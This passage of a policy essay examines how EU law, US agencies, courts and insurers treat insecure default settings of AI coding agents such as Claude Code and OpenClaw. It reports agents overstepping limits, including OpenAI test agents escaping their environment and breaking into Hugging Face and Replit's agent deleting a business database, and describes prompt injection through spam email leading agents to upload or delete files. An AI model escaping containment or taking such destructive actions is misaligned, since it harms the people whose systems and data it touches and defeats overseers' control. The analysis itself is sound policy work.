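Annex I of the Act, reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration". A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for software written to order. The Act defines 51 terms, but this isn't one of them. What it means for a given product depends on a risk assessment that the manufacturer carries out itself:

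1. The manufacturer works out the risks of the product's intended purpose and of any use that is "reasonably foreseeable", given how people behave.
2. It records how each security requirement applies, and justifies any that it thinks doesn't.
3. It designs the product and its settings to deal with those risks.
4. It checks the result, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which products need for sale in the EU.

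According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), most makers can do the fourth step themselves, but products such as firewalls need an independent check. National authorities can take a product off the market and fine its maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" could matter a great deal for approval prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of these prompts, so a maker can now foresee that people will click through them. A maker that relied on prompts alone would have to explain in its assessment why they were enough.

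Makers also can't justify a loose setting by saying that a strict one costs more. Guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, summarized in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), bars makers from judging risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If they can't deal with a risk adequately, they may have to change what the product does.

Even so, people could disagree about whether a particular agent complies, and no test for this is as quick as comparing the passwords of two cameras. Anthropic could argue that automated review makes Claude Code's default secure even with the sandbox off. An authority could reply that the reviewing model let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment.

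Technical standards may narrow the disagreement. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard on general principles in November 2026, with over 30 more in preparation. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products meeting it comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission's examples of products that will get detailed standards include browsers and operating systems, but not coding agents.

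### Who has to comply

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even if it's free. But the Act covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which leaves out much open-source software.

| Who supplies the agent | Role under the Act | Must the default be secure? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells it | Manufacturer | Yes |
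| A company that sells its own version of a free agent | Manufacturer | Yes |
| An organization that sustains a free agent meant for commercial use | Steward | No |
| A person who publishes it without seeking a profit | None | No |
| A website that only hosts the files | None | No |

Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report attacks on flaws in software they help to develop. Fermigier (2026) notes in *Cyber Resilience Act* that they face no fines for neglecting any of these duties.

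Under the Commission's guidance, a company can be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of a nearly identical free one. It could therefore give paying customers a secure default and leave the free edition permissive. Fermigier points out that the guidance goes further than either the English or the French text of the Act, and that the Commission could revise it.

The Act deals better with companies that repackage software. Orrick explains that versions with different configurations count as different products, so a company that sold a copy of an agent with looser defaults, much as IBM did with Sendmail, couldn't use the original developers' safe default as a defense. Someone who uploads a container image with looser defaults and isn't paid for it would normally be outside the Act, however many people download it.

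### A paid coding agent and a volunteer's project

Claude Code is a clear case. By comparison, a programmer in Lisbon might publish a free, open-source coding agent that has no sandbox and runs every command without asking. It would cost €500 a month to maintain, and a donation link on its website would bring in €2,000.

| Question | Claude Code | The volunteer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do users install it themselves? | Yes | Yes |
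| Does it connect to a network? | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone supply it commercially? | Yes, Anthropic sells it | Probably not |
| Who is the manufacturer? | Anthropic | Nobody |
| Must the default be secure from December 2027? | Yes | No |

The donations leave some doubt about whether the programmer counts as a manufacturer. The Act's introduction lists donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but exempts those accepted without the intention of making a profit. The guidance is more lenient. Under it, a donation link isn't a sign of intent to make a profit, even when the donations exceed the costs. If the programmer gave some features only to donors, the donations would in effect be a price, and the programmer could become a manufacturer.

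So the law would apply to the agent with more protection and exempt the one with less. The exemption exists because volunteers might stop publishing if they faced a manufacturer's paperwork, as open-source developers had warned since the Commission proposed the law in 2022. The Act also applies indirectly to volunteers' code, because a company that builds it into a paid product has to check that it doesn't make the product unsafe. But people who download the Lisbon agent directly get no protection from the Act.

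The Act is harder to apply to agents that run on somebody else's computer. Part of Claude Code, including the reviewing model, runs on Anthropic's servers. The Act covers remote parts like this if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product needs them to work. Software that people use only through a website normally falls outside the Act because it is a service. The same remote browser might therefore be covered when someone opens it from an installed app but not when they open it on the maker's website.

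### What applies now and what could escape later

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

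It isn't clear whether this duty covers attacks that exploit a permissive default. OpenClaw's maintainers don't usually count prompt injection as a vulnerability if the agent had no barrier against it. The Act's definition is wider and includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that an attacker can exploit. Under that wording, a commercial maker might have to report an attack in which a spam email got an agent to upload its owner's files, even if no barrier was in place. No authority appears to have ruled on such a case.

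EU lawmakers have not changed either of the Cyber Resilience Act's main dates. In July, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated both dates.

Some agents could still avoid the rule on defaults for a time after December 2027, because further downloads of a version already on the market by then don't count as a new product. An update does count as one if it changes the product's purpose or makes it riskier, so a maker that keeps adding abilities couldn't rely on an old version for long. Under the guidance, the maker wouldn't have to make the whole older product comply even after such an update.

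Makers may also release unfinished software for testing, as long as they label it and limit the testing period. AI companies often call new agents "previews". A preview that millions of people use for a year would be hard to justify as testing, but an authority would have to decide when testing had ended.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act adds few requirements that would affect most agents' defaults. Its strictest duties depend on what a system is for, so an agent that repairs an online shop isn't high-risk just because it can run commands. An agent that ranks job applicants probably is high-risk, and its maker would have to meet rules on human oversight and security, among others.

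A high-risk product also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its documentation shows that it has reached the necessary level of protection. So even in the recruitment case, the AI Act wouldn't necessarily require a safer default than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

The high-risk rules have also been delayed. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes that moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for systems that serve as safety components of other products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that lawmakers postponed the rules without fixing the law's problems.

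### Advice from the United States and its allies

The United States has so far relied on voluntary standards. On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a program for agents. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines", support for shared protocols, and research into how agents identify themselves. NIST also plans security tests that would let consumers compare agents. Published scores could put pressure on makers without any law, because they would be as easy to quote as the number of exposed OpenClaw control pages.

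In its early documents, NIST mostly asked questions. The law firm Pillsbury describes a request for information about securing agents, a paper on how to identify them and limit their permissions, and meetings with people in finance, health care and education. None of this is binding, but Pillsbury says NIST's frameworks often become part of purchasing requirements and of what financial supervisors expect.

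A government department could require every agent it buys to have a sandbox on by default. Makers that wanted the contract would comply, and some might then ship the same version to everyone. But buyers can drop a requirement when suppliers resist, as reportedly happened with the filtering of forged addresses.

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also published joint advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It is for both organizations that build agents and those that use them, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and giving agents lower-risk tasks first.

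That advice is sensible for a company with a security team, but it is less likely to help someone who installs an agent at home, because the maker still chooses the default. Microsoft's advice to use limited accounts on Windows XP had little effect for much the same reason.

### Three rules an inspector might check

The ban on shared passwords worked because it covered a single setting and outsiders could test for compliance. Three rules for agents might be almost as specific and testable.

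| Draft rule | What the inspector would do |
|---|---|
| No unauthenticated remote control: a stranger can't give the agent orders, and no two copies share a login | Install two copies by every method the maker publishes, then try to control each from another machine, without a login and with the other copy's login |
| No network access outside a stated list: until the user changes the list, the agent's tools can reach only the addresses on it | Make every tool try some listed and some unlisted addresses |
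| No irreversible action without review | Ask the agent to do something irreversible and see whether it waits |

**Remote control.** The first rule is nearly as clear as the password ban. Like OpenClaw's login requirement, it would inconvenience users little. It is important to test every published method, including container images and instructions. E2B's instructions for OpenClaw, for example, use a shared token, which would fail the second half of the test.

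A maker might try to pass inspection by protecting the control page while the agent still obeys anyone who messages it on WhatsApp, so the inspector should also send a message from an unknown account. Email is harder because no maker can promise that prompt injection will never work. If the rule covered prompt injection through email, almost every agent that reads email would fail, so the rule would have to apply only to channels on which the agent is meant to take orders.

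**Network access.** An inspector can also test the second rule reliably, because the result depends on the sandbox rather than on the model's behavior, which can vary. On a developer's own computer with default settings, Codex would probably pass and Claude Code would fail.

How inconvenient the rule is depends on the job. Of the 50 monthly tasks in the earlier developer example, 30 need the network. If a list of package sites and the developer's own repository covered 24 of those, the agent would have to ask about the other six, which seems bearable. But someone who wants an agent to compare hotel prices can't list the hotels' websites in advance, so the rule suits coding agents much better than personal assistants.

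A maker could try to escape the rule by calling its coding agent a "general assistant". The Cyber Resilience Act would make this harder, because a product's purpose under the Act depends partly on how it is advertised. It would be more difficult to stop a maker from using a very long list, or a short one that includes GitHub, which is the same gap that NemoClaw leaves. An inspector can check that the agent keeps to its list, but must judge whether the list is too permissive.

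**Irreversible actions.** The third rule covers what people probably fear most, and it is the hardest to test because whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup. Code sent to a repository can usually be withdrawn, unless customers receive it a minute later. Before starting, an inspector would need a list of which actions count as irreversible and in what circumstances.

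"Review" is just as ambiguous. If a person's click counts as review, a maker could comply by using the kind of prompt that Anthropic's testers mostly clicked through. If a model's verdict counts, a maker could install a model that approves everything. The rule could require reviewers to stop, say, 90% of a set of dangerous commands. With 1,000 commands, the inspector could measure that rate to within about two percentage points. But makers would train their reviewers to recognize published examples, so the authority would need to keep the set secret and replace it often.

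It would be easier to require that some actions be reversible. For example, files that an agent deletes could stay recoverable for 30 days. An inspector can test this by having the agent delete a file and then trying to recover it, and keeping the files mainly takes disk space. This doesn't work for payments or emails, so a rule for those would still have to require some kind of approval.

The rules that are easiest to check therefore do the least to prevent harm that an agent causes using its owner's authority. For example, the login rule would have closed OpenClaw's exposed control pages but would not have protected Summer Yue's email.

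### Should anyone fix rules while agents change monthly?

The best argument against fixed rules is that they can keep a weaker protection in place after a better one is available. In early 2026, a legislature might well have required agents to ask a person before running shell commands, as Claude Code then did by default. Such a law would have blocked Anthropic's switch in August to automated review, which gives stronger protection.

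Laws are also slow to take effect. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full five years after it was proposed, while Anthropic took automated review from a preview to the default in about five months. EU lawmakers had this problem in mind when they wrote requirements that set goals without naming a technology.

But the imaginary law would have failed because it required a particular method, the prompt. A rule can require a result instead. The login rule would have suited MongoDB in 2012 as well as OpenClaw in 2026, and either a password or a fingerprint would satisfy it. None of the 2026 redesigns of agents would have made it obsolete. The network rule might become outdated sooner, and the rule about review is already hard to write.

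Vague rules also leave small firms guessing whether they comply. If lawmakers wait for designs to settle, more people will be using the old defaults by the time there is a rule.

Lawmakers could leave the details to rules that are easier to change than a statute, as Britain did by putting its password rule in regulations. The EU uses standards, but these are also slow. The Commission requested them in February 2025, and the first took 21 months. A fixed rule could also expire after two years unless renewed, which would keep a bad rule from lasting.

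Following a short list of rules wouldn't be enough under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a maker's general duty to assess risks would still apply. Even if an agent passed the login test, its maker would still have to explain what happens when the agent reads a stranger's email.

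## Liability and insurance: making someone pay for an unsafe default

Liability is a legal rule that makes one party pay for harm to another. No inspector can predict everything an agent might do after reading a stranger's email, but a court can decide who pays after the agent has deleted somebody's files. Under regulation, a seller who ships a forbidden setting breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt, while liability applies after the harm and lets whoever may have to pay choose the safeguard. An agent's maker could add a sandbox, keep backups of deleted files, or change nothing and pay the claims.

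How much a vendor pays for an unsafe default depends on how many victims win compensation. In the invented camera example, the vendor would switch to the safe default if it had to pay for a third of the damage. If only one victim in five won compensation, it would keep the permissive default.

With insurance, a policyholder pays for the risk of an unsafe default in advance, through the premium. The insurer takes on the uncertain future loss, so it has a reason to ask about unsafe settings before anything goes wrong.

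### Open Wi-Fi in Germany

In May 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that private owners must secure their Wi-Fi with the measures that were usual when they bought the router, including a long personal password. Somebody had offered a pop song for download through a man's Wi-Fi while he was on holiday. He had kept the router's factory security settings and never set a password of his own. The court held that he didn't owe damages for the copying, but the song's owner could get a court order against him and recover the cost of a lawyer's warning letter.

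The court thus held the person who had kept the default liable, and the router's maker paid nothing. In 2016 the same court added that an owner could keep a factory password if it was unique to that router. Britain later made the same distinction in its ban on shared passwords, but the German rule still applied to owners.

The rule also affected cafés and hotels that had left their Wi-Fi open on purpose. In 2014 the German internet industry association eco counted fewer than two open hotspots per 10,000 people in Germany and about 29 in the United Kingdom. The German government accepted that fear of liability was holding back public Wi-Fi, and parliament extended legal protection to Wi-Fi operators in 2016. That September, the EU's highest court ruled that a judge could still order a shopkeeper to put a password on an open network. In 2017 parliament ended operators' liability for warning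 letters and for such orders, though copyright owners can still ask some operators to block particular content.

The comparison with Britain is evidence that the court's rule closed the networks, but not proof, because hotspot businesses also developed differently in the two countries. The evidence is fairly convincing for cafés, which gained little from offering free Wi-Fi and could avoid the risk by switching it off. It is much weaker for homes, because router makers had begun to ship routers with encryption switched on, and home networks also closed in countries without such a rule.

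Any liability rule could lead people to respond as the café owners did. Whoever is liable picks the cheapest way to avoid paying, and that may be to stop offering something useful.

### The Federal Trade Commission's device cases

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. That general standard doesn't mention passwords or settings, but the FTC used it against three makers of cameras and routers.

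| Company and year of complaint | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet, 2013 | A flaw let strangers watch cameras whose owners had required a login | Security program, outside audits for 20 years |
| ASUS, 2016 | Every router had "admin" as its username and password, and a disk-sharing feature was open to anyone by default | Security program, outside audits for 20 years |
| D-Link, 2017 | Camera software contained a fixed "guest" login, among other weaknesses | Security program, outside audits for 10 years, agreed in 2019 |

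The ASUS case was the one most clearly about a permissive default. According to the FTC, attackers got into more than 12,900 storage devices belonging to ASUS customers.

These cases are only partly an example of liability. As with liability, the FTC acted after the products were on sale and mostly left the choice of safeguards to the companies. But the settlements included no compensation for owners. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first violation of this duty, so the companies mainly faced years of audits and the threat of penalties if they broke the order.

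D-Link fought the FTC's case, and in September 2017 a federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had alleged only a risk of harm and hadn't identified anyone who had lost money or data. The surviving claims were about misleading promises, so a company that sold the same insecure cameras without promising security would have been harder to sue.

The orders bound the three companies, but there is little sign that they changed other companies' defaults. Mirai still found plenty of devices with factory passwords in 2016, after two of the three cases. This is imperfect evidence, since many of those devices were older than the ASUS case and came from makers that sold mainly outside the United States.

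### Insurers and multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Insurers started to insist on it after ransomware made cyber insurance unprofitable for some of them. The rating agency Fitch calculated that US insurers' losses on standalone cyber policies rose to about 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of about 42% over the previous five years. By the end of 2021, the insurance broker Marsh reported that US cyber insurance prices had risen 130% in a year.

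Between about 2020 and 2022, insurers added questions to their application forms about whether multi-factor login protected a company's remote access, email and administrator accounts. Companies that answered no often paid more or couldn't get a policy.

A company that gave an insurer false answers about its security could lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor login for administrator access, but Travelers said it used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

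Customers said this pressure worked. In a 2022 survey by Sophos, 97% of organizations with cyber insurance said they had improved their defenses to get better terms. That figure counts any improvement, and Sophos sells security products. In a survey that year by Marsh and Microsoft, 41% said insurers' requirements had influenced their security measures.

Other pressures to adopt multi-factor login came at the same time. In May 2021, criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, after getting in through an account without it. A presidential order that month told federal agencies to adopt multi-factor login. Insurers probably sped up adoption among their customers, but these surveys can't show by how much.

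Insurers did this without changing what software vendors shipped, since most customers only had to turn on a feature they already had. Microsoft had begun turning on multi-factor login for new business customers in October 2019, before most insurers asked about it. But insurers could also reach old installations, because policies usually come up for renewal every year.

### Software under the EU's Product Liability Directive

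*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturer was careful. EU countries must apply these rules to products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026.

The directive's introduction, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), treats AI developers as manufacturers. It also covers software used over the internet, which the Cyber Resilience Act often leaves out. An agent with a remote browser would therefore be covered even if its user only opened it on a website.

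National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law, and many were late. In June, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, listed only Hungary as finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

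The short list of harms that count includes death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't solely for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company whose agent wipes its server gets nothing under these rules.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes |
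| Deletes family photos that the owner can restore free from a backup | Usually no loss to compensate |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are for work |
| Deletes files that someone uses both at work and at home | Probably not |
| Sends a person's tax returns to a stranger | Not by itself, though privacy law may apply |
| Buys the wrong flight or pays a scammer | No, because the person loses only money |

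The directive would not cover most of the losses that agents have caused so far. The database that Replit's agent deleted held business records, and Summer Yue's mailbox was for work. The directive would apply more often if many people let agents manage their private files.

A claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. For someone whose agent has deleted the only copy of their photos, a case might go like this:

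1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible and asks for the maker's records, such as its tests of the default setting.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose what is necessary and proportionate. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure defaults could be one.
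4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
5. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The fourth step matters most for agents because a person can't be expected to explain why a language model chose a command, and under the directive's introduction, a claimant doesn't have to. Countries may apply this step differently, since Faegre Drinker found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts.

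A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A permissive default could fail this test even if the maker warned about it, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts also have to consider how people can be expected to use a product, including with "a lack of concentration", so a maker could hardly count on users reading every approval prompt. The same is true under the Cyber Resilience Act.

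The maker also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker. If a spam email tricks a defective agent into deleting private files, the maker is liable for the whole loss. It can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defense is unpromising for prompt injection because the problem is so well known.

Makers get some protection when they improve a default. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, so a claimant couldn't win just by pointing out that Anthropic had replaced approval prompts with automated review.

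Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer in Lisbon would not be liable under it. If a company built the volunteer's agent into its own product, the company would be liable for defects in the agent's code. An agent's maker doesn't become responsible for an add-on just because the agent can connect to it, so the maker would not be liable for many MCP servers and skills.

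### License terms and the user's consent

Software vendors commonly license programs "as is" and limit what they will pay, sometimes to the price of the subscription. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid paying an injured person for the harms covered. For other losses, the contract can still largely determine who pays. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, and the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

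A license binds only the people who accept it, and the gym member whose waiting-list place OpenClaw canceled had accepted none. But that person would have found it hard to put a value on the lost place, and suing over one gym class would have cost far more than any award.

Consent is harder to judge with an agent than with a camera. Someone who keeps a permissive default hasn't chosen it, but the vendor can argue that the documentation described the setting and the user used the agent anyway. That argument is stronger if the user clicked "always allow", and stronger still if they turned off every check. Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

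This could give makers a reason to choose the weaker protection. An approval prompt gives the maker a record that the user allowed the dangerous command, while automated review gives it a record that its own model did. A company concerned mainly with lawsuits might therefore prefer prompts, even though the reviewing model stopped far more dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The directive weakens this incentive by treating users' predictable inattention as part of normal use. In a US contract dispute, the user's click would probably count for more.

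### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents on 16 November.

Bonta sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure, closely monitored tests but ran models in an environment they could escape, knowing the models were dangerous. Bonta also sues for public nuisance, which lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community.

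California Attorney General Bonta's office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This applies the externality argument from the camera example to a laboratory. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organizations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

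OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

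California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not the defaults it ships. The state itself alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its released models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during testing. A complete victory for the state could therefore change how OpenAI isolates its experiments without changing any setting in Codex.

Its reasoning could still affect products. California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned for years about such risks and knew its models could behave destructively. A plaintiff could similarly cite a maker's published research on approval fatigue to argue that harm was foreseeable. That would help someone harmed by a default the maker knew was weak, but it might also discourage companies from publishing such research. The state can also use a public nuisance claim to protect people who never bought the product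 or accepted its license.

Florida's June suit against OpenAI is closer to an ordinary product case. It concerns ChatGPT as released and includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the dispute is over what a chatbot tells people, so a ruling wouldn't settle how much access an agent should have by default.

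The EU directive wouldn't cover a case like Hugging Face's either, since the victim was a company and the agents were still in testing. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) explained in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that harm during testing is one reason for the renewed calls for such a law. EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to revive the proposal, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

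### What insurers exclude or require for AI agents

If makers and users face larger claims, insurers could again ask about settings. So far, some have found it easier to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest one, a business's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

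Both exclusions apply regardless of how the customer configured the AI. A company that runs its agents in a sandbox with no network access loses the same cover as one that runs them without restrictions, so the exclusions give it no reason to choose the sandbox.

Cyber insurance is more relevant than general liability insurance to most agents, because general liability policies often exclude lost data anyway. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording clarifying that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. That wording may not cover an agent that misunderstands its owner and deletes a database, since nobody broke in and the agent used a valid login. The new European rules could also leave gaps. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, advises them to check whether existing business policies still cover their customers.

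The closest thing to a policy that names permission settings comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines insurance for agents with a security standard called AIUC-1. The standard includes limits on what an agent can access and safeguards against unauthorized tool calls. A business has its agent tested against the standard and can then buy insurance. This rewards particular safeguards, as the questions about multi-factor login did, but it is for companies that seek certification. An insurer is unlikely to ask about a personal agent that someone installs at home.

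An ordinary cyber insurer could ask on its application form whether a company's coding agents run in a sandbox that users can't turn off. The company's administrators can enforce that for everyone, so the answer could stay true until renewal. Asking whether employees read approval prompts would be useless, because almost every applicant would say yes and the insurer couldn't check.

Insurers learned from thousands of ransomware claims that multi-factor login was worth requiring. They have far fewer claims involving agents, and they can't yet tell how much a sandbox reduces losses compared with automated review. Until they can, an insurer that offered a discount for either would have to guess how large to make it.
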